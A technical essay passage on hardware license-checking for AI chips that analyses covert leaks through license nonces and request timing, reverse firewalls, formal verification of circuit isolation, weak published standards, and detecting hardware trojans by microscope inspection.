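The gateway can combine each chip's 1,000 nonces into one request instead of forwarding them all. It does this with a hash function, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that nobody can feasibly reverse. The gateway hashes the nonces in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single 32-byte value remains, which the issuer signs. Each block needs only ten of the intermediate results to check that the license covers its own nonce, because ten rounds of pairing can cover 1,024 nonces.

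The 100,000 chips would then send 6.4 MB a day, and leaking a terabyte would take more than 400 years. But a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so if a tampered circuit on the chip combined the nonces, it could send the key in a single request. The gateway should therefore combine them. Tampered blocks that knew one another's nonces could still influence the result by trial and error. Forcing ten chosen bits would take about 1,000 tries, the same figure Anderson and colleagues give for hiding ten bits in a signature.

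**Predictable nonces.** Petrie's alternative block uses its ID and a running count of licenses instead of a random number. If the manufacturer gives the owner a list of IDs when the chips arrive, the IDs can't contain any of the owner's data, because the chips haven't processed any yet. The gateway can then work out what each block should send and reject any message that differs. It could also write the requests itself, so the blocks wouldn't have to send anything.

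This is the most complete protection for the content of the messages, but it has drawbacks. Each license uses up some of the block's permanent memory. The issuer can also use the ID to identify the chip, which makes it easier to refuse a particular owner. Because every restart requires another license, the count shows how often a chip has restarted.

Mixing block types, as Petrie recommends, would partly reopen the channel. If 100 of a chip's 1,000 blocks still used random nonces, those blocks could send 1,600 bytes of hidden data per round, enough for 50 encryption keys.

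**Joint randomness.** The block and the owner can also create the nonce together, so that neither controls it. Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, in *One TPM to Bind Them All*, designed such a method in 2017 for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip found in many computers. For a license request, it would work like this:

1. The block picks a random 128-bit value a and sends the gateway only the hash of a. This commits the block to a without revealing it.
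2. The gateway picks its own random value b and sends it to the block.
3. The block reveals a, and the gateway checks it against the hash.
4. Both compute the nonce n = a ⊕ b, where ⊕ means comparing the values bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. The gateway sends only n to the issuer.

The order of the steps protects both sides. If the block saw b before committing to a, it could choose a value that made n encode stolen data. A dishonest owner who saw a before choosing b could make n equal an old nonce and reuse the license issued for that nonce.

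Replay protection is as strong as before because, if a is random, n is random however the owner chooses b, and the chance of matching an old license is still about 10⁻²⁵. Likewise, if b is random, n is random even when a tampered block chooses a, so n carries none of the owner's data.

A tampered block can still refuse to finish. After step 2 it can compute n, so it could refuse to reveal a until n matches the data it is hiding. To hide one bit per nonce, it would have to refuse about half the time, and 1,000 such blocks would produce about 1,000 refusals per round. Honest blocks would almost never refuse, so the gateway could raise an alarm after a handful of refusals.

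A single refusal could still leak about ten bits if outsiders can tell which of the 1,000 blocks refused. The gateway can hide which block refused by sending a random value in place of the missing nonce. The license issued for that value will not work on any block, so the substitution doesn't weaken the lock.

A variation on this method would prevent the block from choosing what the issuer receives. The block sends the gateway a random value, or nonce. The gateway hashes the nonce together with its own secret random value and sends only the hash to the issuer. When the license returns, the gateway gives the block the secret value so that the block can recompute the hash and check the license. By then, the request has already been sent, so the block can't influence it. An old license would still be useless, because nobody can feasibly find a secret value that makes a new nonce produce an old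 hash.

The gateway could treat a combined request the same way, so that each chip sent only 32 bytes, which a tampered block could not control. This needs a 256-bit hash, because with a shorter one a dishonest owner could search for two requests that produce the same hash. Cryptographers should try to break this variation before a manufacturer builds it permanently into a chip, even though it is simple enough to look safe.

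| Remedy | What it closes | What stays open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combined request per chip | Theft of large files | A key could fit in one request if a tampered circuit does the combining; request times | More hashing in every block |
| Block ID and counter | Any hidden choice of content | The issuer sees which chip is asking and how often it restarts; request times | Permanent memory that runs out |
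| Joint random nonce | Chosen content | Refusing to finish; request times | Extra messages between each block and the gateway |
| Gateway adds a secret value and hashes | Chosen content and selective refusal | Not responding at all; request times | A new design that needs a security proof |

The two remedies that rely on the owner's random values fail if the gateway's random number generator is faulty. The owner is then no worse off than with Petrie's main design, because the block's random value still prevents replay and the gateway holds no signing key.

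### Sending licenses through a one-way link

Random nonces have to leave the data center to reach the license issuer, even when the owner has helped to create them. If the nonces come from a counter instead, the issuer can sign licenses in advance, so no nonce has to be sent out. The licenses can then enter through a one-way link, as Davidad requires for flexHEG.

A one-way link for licenses is most useful at sites with no other outgoing connection. A company that serves customers over the internet already sends out large amounts of data, which the link would not stop. The company should still control its license traffic, because data could easily be hidden in random-looking messages that nobody can inspect.

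The drawback of a one-way link is that the owner has to keep some unused licenses on site. A chip that restarts needs a new license at once, but the issuer can't learn about the restart through the link, so it has to send spares ahead of time. If there were three spares, someone who seized the data center could run the chips for up to four days with one-day licenses, or up to four weeks with seven-day licenses.

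The issuer can limit this stockpile by sending a small batch each day. It can also repeat a batch in case some licenses get lost, because each license works only once. However, it can't tell which spares the owner has used. Unless it gets reports by another route, it must either let unused spares pile up or leave a frequently restarting chip without a license.

Some sites could instead keep random nonces and strictly limit how much data leaves the site. The gateway could combine the nonces from every block in the data center, add a secret random value and produce one 32-byte request. The request would be 64 characters in hexadecimal, short enough for an employee to carry out on a sheet of paper. The license would be a single signature of about 64 bytes, which the employee could type in by hand.

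This would give the issuer less control over individual chips. A data center with 100,000 chips and 1,000 blocks per chip has 100 million blocks, so combining their nonces takes 27 rounds of pairing. That many rounds can cover about 134 million nonces, which leaves room for 34,000 smuggled chips under the same license, so the issuer would have to count the chips by inspection. Someone would also have to make a trip for every renewal and after every restart that the site could not wait out.

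A one-way link also doesn't stop hidden messages from coming in. Petrie's licenses use ECDSA, which allows many valid signatures for the same message. A dishonest issuer could generate about 1,000 signatures for each license and pick one that contained the ten bits it wanted. Across 1,000 blocks, that would send up to 10,000 hidden bits to each chip per renewal. A correctly built block would ignore them, but a tampered one might treat them as a secret command to halt.

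A signature scheme that allows only one valid signature per message, such as BLS or a simple form of RSA, would prevent the issuer from hiding a command in the signature. The owner can read the rest of the license, so the issuer could not hide a command there either. Switching to such a scheme would change the size of the checking circuit, and neither BLS nor RSA resists quantum computers.

A flexHEG chip has a similar problem with the messages it sends, because its guarantee processor would sign claims about the chip's work. A tampered processor could hide data in those signatures, much like the sensor in the missile silo. Anderson and colleagues found that ElGamal, an older relative of ECDSA, could hide large amounts of data without the signer revealing the whole signing key. They showed that designers can avoid this channel by using a mathematical group of prime order, as standard DSA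 does, but the slower trial-and-error channel remains.

### What the timing of requests reveals

Even a request whose content is fully controlled reveals when the gateway sent it, and in Petrie's design a busy chip needs a new license sooner. Suppose a license covers one day of work at full speed. A fully loaded chip would need a new one every day, a half-loaded chip every two days, and an idle chip hardly ever. With records from 100,000 chips, the issuer could estimate when a company started training a model, how many chips it used and when it finished.

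This leak occurs even if every circuit works as designed. A tampered chip could leak more by choosing when to send each request. If it can send a request in any minute of a 12-hour period, the timing of each request can carry up to 9.5 bits. Sending a 256-bit key would take 27 requests, which 27 chips could send in one 12-hour period or one chip could send in two weeks. Copying a terabyte this way would take thousands of years.

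A fixed schedule hides the timing of license requests better than random delays, which an observer can average out over many requests. The gateway sends one request for every chip at set times, whether or not the chip needs a license, and makes every request the same length. If a chip has failed or is switched off, the gateway sends a random value in place of its request, so the issuer can't count the working chips.

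Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz leave timing out of their formal model but warn that any practical system must deal with it. They suggest fixing the time between receiving a message and forwarding the reply. That would not be enough for licenses, because a busy chip would request one sooner and a fixed delay would postpone the request without hiding that difference. The gateway has to send requests on its own schedule instead of waiting for the chips.

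If licenses come on a schedule, each one has to cover the most work a chip could do before the next arrives. A lightly used chip would then receive far more than it needs, so a cap on the allowance is essential.

With two scheduled requests a day, a chip that restarts just after one of them would sit idle for almost 12 hours. Sending an extra request would avoid the wait but reveal the restart. Hourly requests would limit the wait to an hour. If each of 100,000 chips sent one combined request an hour for its 1,000 blocks, they would send 2.4 million requests and 77 MB of data a day. The issuer would have to sign about 28 licenses a second, compared with about 28,000 if each block needed its own.

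Hourly licenses would not suit blocks that count licenses, because 2,000 bits of permanent memory would last only 83 days. But with a one-way link, those blocks send no requests, so there are no request times to hide. If the site needs extra licenses after several restarts, asking for them will still reveal that something went wrong.

### What cryptographers have proved

Research on hidden channels has followed two main strategies. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz credit Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway with arguing for the first, which is to remove the device's choice over what it sends. If an encryption method uses numbers in sequence instead of random ones, and each message has only one valid encrypted form, a tampered device has nowhere to put extra data. Counter-based nonces in license checking follow this approach. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz's own strategy is to let an outside machine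 add fresh randomness, as the gateway does in a joint nonce.

An earlier paper, Desmedt's *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, proposed a practical authentication system that provably has no hidden channel and discussed using it for treaty verification and international banking.

The TPM work by Camenisch and colleagues is the result closest to the license problem. A TPM can vouch that a computer is genuine without revealing which computer it is. A flaw in the existing standard made it impossible to prove that nobody could forge these statements. Other researchers had proposed that the TPM add a nonce of its own choosing to each signature. This made the proof possible, but it also gave a tampered TPM a place to hide a user's identity or its own secret key. License nonces, which are also a security measure, create the same kind of hidden channel.

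Camenisch and colleagues proved that, with the joint nonce, a tampered TPM can block a statement but can't hide data in one it completes. The proof treats the hash function as ideal. It also assumes that the computer containing the TPM is honest and that outsiders can't tell when the computer and the TPM communicate, so it doesn't cover leaks through timing. The method needed only small changes to existing TPM commands, and the industry group that writes the standard had already adopted some of them.

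This is good evidence that joint randomness is practical in a cheap security chip, but it doesn't prove that a license system would be safe. A TPM works with one computer, whereas thousands of blocks would share each AI chip, and tampered blocks might coordinate. But the license nonce is simpler than a TPM's anonymous signature, so a proof for it should be easier.

*Subversion-resilient enhanced privacy ID* (Faonio, Fiore and colleagues, 2020) extends this research to EPID, the anonymous signature scheme that Intel has used in its SGX security hardware. The paper's version of EPID is meant to stay secure even if the hardware has been subverted to leak identifying information or its signing key through its signatures.

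Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz give a more general definition. Their reverse firewall is a machine that sits between a user's computer and the outside world and can change messages in both directions. It prevents leaks if an outsider can't tell whether the computer behind it has been tampered with. It must also let a computer that hasn't been tampered with work as intended. The firewall has no access to the computer's secrets, so the owner doesn't need to trust it any more than the network.

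They also want owners to be able to place several firewalls in a row and stay protected as long as one of them works correctly. In a license system, the data center and its largest customer could each supply a gateway. With the hashing method, the second gateway could hash the request again with its own secret value, and each block would need one extra step to check the license. The joint random nonce would be harder to extend to a second gateway, because that gateway can't change the nonce without the block's help.

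The paper's most general result is a way to convert any protocol into one whose firewalls prevent leaks to an eavesdropper. This would protect the owner from someone who taps the line to the issuer. But the issuer takes part in the protocol and may be the accomplice, so a license system needs the stronger guarantee against leaks to other participants. Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz achieve that for some protocols, but not through the general conversion.

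They also point out that if a protocol is meant to let one party send the other a message of its choice, a firewall can't keep a tampered sender from leaking data in that message unless the firewall breaks the protocol. A license request doesn't need such a message. But if the issuer also asked each chip to report its temperature, error count or amount of work done, a tampered chip could choose the numbers it sent. A report with four 32-bit numbers would add 128 bits, as much as another nonce, and a gateway could not replace them with random values. Designers should therefore leave such reports out of license requests, or take the figures from instruments that the owner controls.

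Later papers have applied reverse firewalls to everyday communication systems. *Designing Reverse Firewalls for the Real World* covers a complete secure connection, from the key exchange to the data that follows. *Guarding the Signal* (2025) extends the approach to secure messaging. Both concern software protocols in which a firewall can alter messages in transit. In a license system, the gateway can do this only if the blocks have circuits that accept the altered messages, so the designer has to include those circuits before manufacture.

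## Isolating the license circuit from the owner's data before manufacture

Petrie makes security blocks hard to remove by giving each one part of the chip's real work, such as adding numbers or routing data. The blocks therefore handle the owner's data. A block that adds two numbers has to read them and produce the sum, so a faulty or malicious block could leak the numbers or change the sum. A gateway can control what leaves the data center in license requests, but it can't correct a wrong sum. It is safer to design the chip so that the license circuit never receives the data, and to check this before manufacture, while engineers can still see and change every wire.

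### Where to put the license check

A license block could compute on the owner's data, route that data, or only supply an enable signal, a single wire that controls whether ordinary logic can run.

| What the block does | What it can read | What it can change | How hard it is to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computes on data | Every number it works on | Every result it produces | Hardest, because the chip loses part of its arithmetic |
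| Routes data | The address, and the contents too if they pass through the block | The destination, and possibly the contents | Hard, because the chip loses a junction |
| Supplies an enable signal | Only that an operation took place | Only whether the ordinary logic runs | Easiest, because the logic stays complete without it |

A license block that adds two 32-bit numbers reads 64 bits per operation, or 16 GB a second at two billion operations a second. Nonces couldn't carry that much data, but they could carry an encryption key. Model weights have to pass through the arithmetic circuits, while keys normally stay in separate circuits. Designers should keep license blocks out of the key circuits and off any path that carries unencrypted keys.

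Petrie's minimal routing switch needs only the first bit of a packet's address, so the rest of the packet can travel on wires outside the license block. The block can then at worst send the packet the wrong way. If the whole packet passes through the block, the block can read and alter all of it.

A compromise would keep the adder and the license check physically mixed together, as Petrie recommends, but separate them logically. The license check would send the adder an enable signal and receive one pulse per operation to count down the usage allowance. No other wire would connect them, so the license check would never receive the numbers being added. Anyone removing the check would still have to work among the adder's transistors, thousands of times per chip. This lock would be weaker than one in which the check and the arithmetic form a single circuit, but nobody can say how much weaker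 until someone builds a prototype and attacks it.

Even the pulse can reveal something about the data. Some processors finish a multiplication early or skip it when one of the numbers is zero. If a block counted only completed multiplications, its allowance would fall more slowly on data with many zeros. Counting the clock cycles while the unit is on would reveal less.

The circuit that collects the nonces also needs to be isolated from the owner's data. Petrie suggests that one of the microcontrollers already on Nvidia's chips could do this collecting. However, Petrie and Aarne cite a report that some of these microcontrollers run a system processor with full access to the GPU, including the memory controllers. If that processor collected the nonces, it could copy the owner's data into license requests even if the blocks were well isolated. A small dedicated collector with no connection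 to memory would be safer.

### Why a halted chip must not return wrong numbers

When the allowance reaches zero, Petrie's block halts the function it controls. The designer has to define what halting means for an adder, because its output wires always carry some value. If a halted adder outputs zeros, the next circuit may treat them as an answer. For example, if a chip adds 1,000 numbers of similar size and a halted block turns one of them into zero, the total would be about 0.1% too low, which could easily pass for noise in an AI calculation.

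Producing wrong results frustrates an unlicensed user, but a lawful owner whose license lapses by accident needs the job to stop instead. If 10,000 chips stop visibly and the owner restarts from a copy saved an hour earlier, the lost work is worth $20,000 at the rental value assumed earlier of $2 per chip per hour. If the chips produce wrong numbers for a week before anyone notices, the loss is about $3.4 million, and the owner may not know which results to throw away.

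Each result needs a valid flag, an extra signal that the next circuit checks before it uses the result. When the license runs out, the block should finish the operation in progress and then set the flag to 0. The next circuit waits, and after a short fixed time the chip stops the job and reports the reason to the owner. Digital designers already use such flags widely, so adding them should cost little.

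The block should also warn the owner's software before the allowance runs out, so that the software can save its work. This warning should go only to the owner, because it would show the issuer how busy the chip had been.

### Comparing two runs

To test for non-interference, an engineer runs the design twice with different user data but the same license inputs, including the random values and any licenses that arrive. The engineer must keep the operation pulses the same in both runs, because the gateway's fixed schedule handles request timing separately. Whatever the user data, each license output wire must match between the runs in every clock cycle. Comparing every cycle also catches an output that has the right value but arrives early or late.

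A toy block shows how the test works. It has six signals, each one bit wide:

- a and b are the owner's numbers.
- e is the enable signal, which is 1 while the block has allowance left.
- r is a random bit from the ring oscillator.
- s = e · (a ⊕ b) is the last digit of the sum, or 0 if the block has halted.
- n is the nonce bit that goes to the issuer.

In the correct design, n = r. But Petrie also suggests combining several sources of randomness, and an engineer might decide that the adder's output would make a convenient second source. One extra wire then changes the nonce to n = r ⊕ s. Here are two runs with e = 1:

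| Cycle | r in both runs | a, b in run 1 | n in run 1 | a, b in run 2 | n in run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

In cycle 2 the random bit is the same but the nonces differ, so the owner's data has affected the license output and the design fails.

A checker would make two software copies of the circuit, give them the same license inputs, let their data inputs take any values and look for cases where the license outputs differ. The toy block has only 64 combinations of e, r and two sets of numbers, and 16 of them produce a mismatch. With 32-bit numbers, the two copies would have 128 bits of data between them, too many to try every combination, so the checker would use a SAT solver, a program that either finds values satisfying a set of logical conditions or proves that none exist. Circuits with memory are harder to check because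 a leak may appear only after many cycles.

The extra wire does no harm as long as r is perfectly random and secret, because n is then random too. But if the oscillator sticks at 0, n equals s and every nonce bit carries the owner's data. The designer should therefore remove the wire instead of relying on r. Zhao's MIT thesis (2024) develops a formal definition of security for hardware that contains random number generators.

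The owner's data could also affect the nonces without a wire connecting them. An oscillator's speed varies with voltage and temperature, and both depend on how active the neighboring circuits are. A check of the logic can't detect this effect, so engineers would have to measure it on test chips. Adding the owner's randomness at the gateway would protect against it.

### Checking that the results are unchanged

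For the matching integrity check, the engineer compares the design with the plain-wire version. While the license is valid, both versions must give the same results for the same data, either in the same cycle or after a fixed delay. Once the license expires, the valid flag must be 0.

The toy block fails this test even without the extra wire. When e = 1, s always equals a ⊕ b, as it should. When e = 0, s is always 0, which is wrong for two of the four combinations of a and b. The designer can fix this by adding a valid flag v that equals e. The checker then has to confirm that, in every cycle, either v = 0 or s = a ⊕ b.

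The comparison must cover every possible license as well as all the owner's data. Otherwise a block could pass testing but change its results when a particular license arrived. Ordinary testing cannot rule this out, because a 64-byte signature has 2⁵¹² possible values. The check is much easier if the enable signal is the only wire from the license side to the adder, because the contents of a license can then affect only whether the adder runs.

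### Tracking data through a design

Information-flow tracking looks for leaks with one copy of the circuit instead of two. It gives every signal an extra bit, called a taint, that shows whether protected data may have influenced it. In the toy block, the engineer would mark a and b as tainted. The taint would spread to s and through the extra wire to n, where the tool would raise an alarm.

The main difficulty with information-flow tracking is false alarms. *Efficient Hardware Information-Flow Tracking for Pre-Silicon Security Testing* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AND gate, whose output is 1 only if both inputs are 1. If a public input is 0, the output is 0 whatever the secret input is, so no secret passes. A crude rule that taints the output (marks it as carrying secret data) whenever either input is tainted would raise a false alarm here. Precise rules also account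 for the inputs' values, but they make simulation much slower.

On a processor core with 136,000 cells (basic parts such as adders and selectors), an earlier precise method called CellIFT slowed simulation by a factor of 144. Fan and colleagues' tool starts with crude rules and adds precision only where a false alarm shows it is needed, which on that core was 751 cells. Across six processor designs, it reduced the average slowdown from a factor of about 35 to 1.8. Using only crude rules was slower than either method, with a slowdown factor of 67, because the computer spent most of its time investigating false alarms.

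Fan and colleagues tested whether data in a processor could affect when its instructions finished. They ran 200,000 random programs of 50 instructions on each core and found no real leak. A chip running two billion instructions a second would finish those ten million in five thousandths of a second. Fast simulation makes larger tests practical, but it can still miss a leak that needs a rare input or a long wait.

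Meza and Kastner (2023), in *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification*, also used this method on a real security chip, OpenTitan. OpenTitan is an open-source root of trust, which checks a computer's software as it starts and protects its keys. They mapped the controller for its permanent memory as 11,579 signals with 32,084 possible flows between them, then tracked a built-in encryption key through one basic test. Information derived from the key reached 11 of the controller's 19 outputs. Two more had a path from the key that the test didn't activate, and the other six had no path.

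An engineer has to judge whether each of these 11 flows discloses the key, because the controller uses the key to scramble other secrets, so some outputs depend on it without revealing it. Rizzo and Oberg report in *Security verification of an open source hardware root of trust* that intermediate values of the key unexpectedly appeared at the output of the scrambling circuit. The team rated the risk as low because the controller still protected those values at its own outputs, but OpenTitan fixed the design.

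Rizzo worked on OpenTitan, and Oberg's company, Cycuity, sells the tracking tool, so both had an interest in reporting success. Still, the IEEE Computer Society's *OpenTitan Security Verification* (2025), a summary of the journal article by Meza, Restuccia and colleagues, also reports that the work led to a patch.

The designer of a license block should aim for outputs that have no path from the owner's data. A program can search the map of connections for such paths without running any tests. In the faulty toy block, it would find a path from a to s to n, and removing the extra wire would eliminate that path. In the logically separated block, the operation pulse would be the only path left to examine.

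### Proving that a circuit reveals nothing else

Formal proofs can cover every input and runs of any length. *Verifying Hardware Security Modules with Information-Preserving Refinement* (Athalye, Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2022) introduced Knox, a framework for such proofs. The engineer first writes a short specification of how the device should answer each command. The proof shows that an imaginary emulator that can only query the specification could reproduce every signal on the device's wires at every clock cycle, so the wires reveal nothing beyond what the specification allows.

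Knox's developers verified three simple security devices. One generates one-time passwords and has 360 lines of software and 2,950 lines of Verilog, a language for describing circuits. Its specification is only ten lines long, not counting the password algorithm.

Knox could not handle public-key cryptography, which Petrie's main design needs, but its successor, Parfait, can. In *Modular Verification of Secure and Leakage-Free Systems* (2024), Athalye, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues used Parfait to verify a device that signs messages with ECDSA, the algorithm that Petrie proposes for licenses. They proved that 13,500 lines of Verilog and 2,300 lines of software reveal no more than a 40-line specification allows. Checking the hardware proof took a computer 80 hours. Moving the application to a different processor took two hours of a developer's time and another 100 hours of checking.

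A license block should be easier to verify in one respect, because it only checks signatures and holds no private key. If the manufacturer published the design and the proof, a buyer could probably repeat the verification in a few days on an ordinary server.

The proof covers digital signals but not leaks through power use, temperature or electromagnetic radiation. Athalye and colleagues had to replace the multiplier in one processor and remove a type of reset from both, so the result applies only to the modified designs. They expect faster, more complex processors to need new techniques.

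*Foundational Verification of Hardware Against Timing-Channel-Aware Contracts* (Lau, 2026) proves that programs on a shared two-core processor behave, including in their timing, as if each had its own machine, with only specified connections between them. This property fits license checking well. A designer could require the license circuit to behave as if it were on a separate chip, connected to the rest only by the enable signal and the operation pulse.

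Lau's proof could also be reused when the design changed. Adding a memory cache took three to four weeks, but the proofs for the processor core stayed the same. Chipmakers redesign accelerators often, so a proof they had to restart each time would soon be out of date.

Lau describes a bug that testing might not reveal, in which a counter runs past its maximum and starts again from zero. The usage allowance could fail in the same way. At two billion operations a second, a 51-bit counter can hold about 13 days of work. If a seven-day license arrived with 6.5 days remaining, the total would pass the maximum and leave only about 11 hours. With renewals every 12 hours, a fully licensed chip would then halt for about 45 minutes. A simulation would have to cover 86 trillion clock cycles to reach this bug from a fresh start, whereas a proof would cover every value of the counter. A simple fix is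 to make the counter stay at its maximum instead of starting again.

### How far this is from a full accelerator

None of these results covers an AI accelerator. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, about two million times as many as one of Petrie's blocks. But the owner would need a proof for only one block, plus checks that the other copies are identical and that only the approved wires connect each block to its surroundings. If 10,000 blocks each had one enable wire and one pulse wire, there would be 20,000 approved connections, which a program could check easily.

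The first step looks achievable with current methods, since the proofs for security devices already cover similar functions. Checking the connections is harder to arrange because it requires the manufacturer's full design. An independent laboratory could run this check under a confidentiality agreement and publish the result. Each kind of block on the chip would need its own proof.

Chipmakers have some relevant experience. Petrie and Aarne report that the security logic on Nvidia's microcontrollers appears to be formally verified. But *LLM for SoC Security* (2023), a survey of how language models could help secure chips, put verification at over 70% of the resources and time spent on chip design.

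AI could reduce that effort without the owner having to trust it, because a proof checker applies the same rules whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. Someone still has to confirm that the specification is right, but a 40-line specification is short enough for several independent experts to read closely. Some automation doesn't need a language model. For example, Fan and colleagues' tool uses a conventional solver to do work that engineers previously did by inspection.

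### What open review can miss

Publishing the design lets owners and outside experts look for faults that the manufacturer missed or concealed. This is practical on a large scale. The OpenTitan project, which publishes its design, reports more than 300 contributors and 446,000 lines of design and test code, and its chips ship in Chromebooks. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes work with Google and lowRISC, a company that develops OpenTitan, to find weaknesses in the physical chip. lowRISC's *OpenTitan's Pre-Silicon Security Simulation and Verification* covers simulated physical attacks on the design before manufacture.

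Even an open design can contain parts that outsiders can't inspect. OpenTitan's *OTP Controller Technical Specification* describes an open controller that works with a proprietary memory component from another supplier. License blocks that store a count in antifuses would probably also rely on memory that outsiders can't inspect, and the owner would have to treat that memory as untrusted.

Reviewers can also miss flaws in a design they have read. *Why the alleged ESP32 backdoor couldn't happen here*, from CHERIoT, a project that builds secure systems for small devices, argues that hiding a deliberate flaw in source code is much easier than finding one. CHERIoT therefore generates a complete list of what each software component can access, so a reviewer can limit the damage even if the component is malicious. The same approach suits license blocks, because a reviewer can check a short list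 of wires more reliably than the intentions behind thousands of lines of Verilog.

A published standard can contain a weakness. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the U.S. standards agency NIST published in 2006. The standard used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q, without an adequate explanation of where they came from. The generator multiplies P by its secret internal state to get the next state, then multiplies Q by that state to get its output.

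In 2007 the cryptographers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out that anyone who chose the points so that P = dQ and kept d could multiply an output point by d to find the generator's next state, and therefore all its later output. The generator drops 16 bits from each output, but trying all 65,536 possibilities is easy. In 2013 leaked documents strengthened the suspicion about the NSA, and NIST withdrew the generator the following year.

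A circuit that followed this standard exactly could pass an open review, a non-interference check and a formal proof, because all three would compare it with a weak specification. The risk for a chip owner is mainly in the gateway, which adds random values to license requests to stop hidden messages. If the gateway used such a generator, a tampered block containing d might predict the next random value and choose its own value to encode stolen data.

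Aarne and Petrie recommend that designers justify every choice in detail to partners who don't trust them. For fixed numbers, this could mean deriving them by a published method that leaves no room for hidden choices. An unexplained choice may be a safeguard rather than a trap. DES, an older encryption standard that attracted similar suspicion, contained unexplained tables that turned out to protect it against an attack not yet publicly known. A full explanation would have helped users tell which it was.

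Where countries can't agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs each build a guarantee processor and that the device compare their outputs. One bloc's backdoor would then work only if the other bloc's processor behaved the same way. However, locking the device at every disagreement would halt legitimate use more often.

The design can also change after the review. Before manufacture, engineers normally add scan chains, which link a chip's memory elements so that factory equipment can read them during testing. A chain that ran through both the arithmetic and the license circuit would create the kind of path the earlier checks had excluded. The license circuit should have its own chain, and the manufacturer should permanently disable that chain after testing.

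Reviewers should therefore repeat the connection search on the final layout files and publish a hash of the files they approved. Any later edit would change the hash, showing that the checks need to be run again. The hash cannot show whether the chips the factory makes match those files.

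## Checking that manufactured chips match the approved design

Most companies that design chips don't own an advanced factory, so they send the approved layout to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others. The foundry turns the layout into masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer of the circuit onto silicon. Someone could alter the masks, the finished chips, or the layout files on their way to the foundry, and no check on the approved design would detect the change.

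A hardware trojan is a malicious change made to a chip during design or manufacture. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) traces the first public discussion of trojans to the U.S. Department of Defense in 2005. As examples of what a trojan might do, the paper gives a kill switch and an information leak, two of the harms that license-checking hardware must not cause.

The cheapest protection is to control the layout files. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) recommends that designers authenticate the layout they submit, restrict access to it and log every change. These steps make the layout harder to intercept but can't stop a dishonest foundry from altering it.

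### Why ordinary tests miss a hidden change

Manufacturers test chips before shipping them, but mainly for accidental defects. A functional test feeds values into the chip and compares its outputs with those the design should produce. A broken adder gets many ordinary sums wrong, so a modest number of tests will probably expose it. But a chip with a trojan, a hidden malicious circuit, can behave correctly until it receives one secret value. If that value is 64 bits long, a tester who tries a billion values a second would need about 585 years to try them all.

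Ten thousand chips working in parallel would finish in three weeks, if they all contained the same trojan and someone noticed its effect. With a 128-bit value, they would need about 10¹⁸ years.

Factory tests that use scan chains examine the circuit in more detail. But Andrew Huang's *IRIS (Infra-Red, in situ) Project Updates*, published on bunniestudios, points out that they rely on the circuit to test itself. An altered circuit could detect the test and produce the same output as the original. Huang suggests letting users run the scan test before the chain is permanently disabled. For license circuits, an independent laboratory could run the test before the manufacturer seals them.

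Dorschel and colleagues still recommend routine functional and electrical tests, including measurements of power use, because they cost little and leave the chip intact.

### How an inspection works

Physical inspection looks for the altered circuit itself, so the inspector doesn't need to know the trigger. It usually goes like this:

1. The owner or an independent inspector picks chips at random after delivery. A manufacturer that picked the samples could hand over clean ones.
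2. A technician grinds away most of the silicon from the back of the chip and dissolves the rest with a chemical. This exposes the logic gates, which sit beneath the wiring, and destroys the chip.
3. A scanning electron microscope, which forms images with electrons instead of light, photographs the exposed layer in overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles into one picture.
4. Software lines the picture up with the approved layout and compares them cell by cell. A cell is a ready-made group of transistors that performs one simple function.
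5. People examine each mismatch to decide whether it is dust, a poor image or a real change.

Pictures taken from the back of the chip show the cells but little of the wiring above them. To check all the wiring, a technician has to remove and photograph one layer at a time, which takes much longer.

### A blind test on four chips

Puschner and colleagues tried this method on chips from four manufacturing processes. Each process is named for a length in nanometers (nm), and a smaller number means smaller transistors. A "red team" introduced ten differences between each chip and its layout at random positions, four representing added cells and six representing replaced cells. A "blue team" then had to find them.

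| Process | Cells on the chip | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. It also raised 517 false alarms, 161 of which Puschner and colleagues attribute to dust or debris. Added cells were easier to find because they stood out from the filler that normally occupies unused space.

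All three misses were on the 28 nm chip, where the team found only three of the six replaced cells. Six cells are too few to give a reliable miss rate. If every replacement had the same chance of escaping notice, that chance could plausibly be from 12% to 88%. The red team also picked its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would try to pick ones that are hard to see.

Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the same images to find out whether a better microscope would have caught the missed cells. They compared the positions of vias, the small vertical connections that appear as bright dots in each cell. Their method found all 24 replaced cells and cut the false alarms for replacements at 28 nm from 343 to 91. But at 65 nm, bright flaws in the images raised the false alarms from 6 to more than 5,000. The test data were already public when they developed the method, so a new blind test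 would be stronger evidence.

Dorschel and colleagues also found that sharper images alone would not be enough. In every process they studied, some cells with different functions looked almost or exactly alike. At 28 nm, their method could not distinguish five such pairs. On a scale where 1 means identical, the average pair of cells scored 0.5 at 28 nm, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 in the older processes. They expect cells to look even more alike in smaller processes, which would make AI chips harder to check. Nvidia's H100, for example, is made in a 5 nm-class process.

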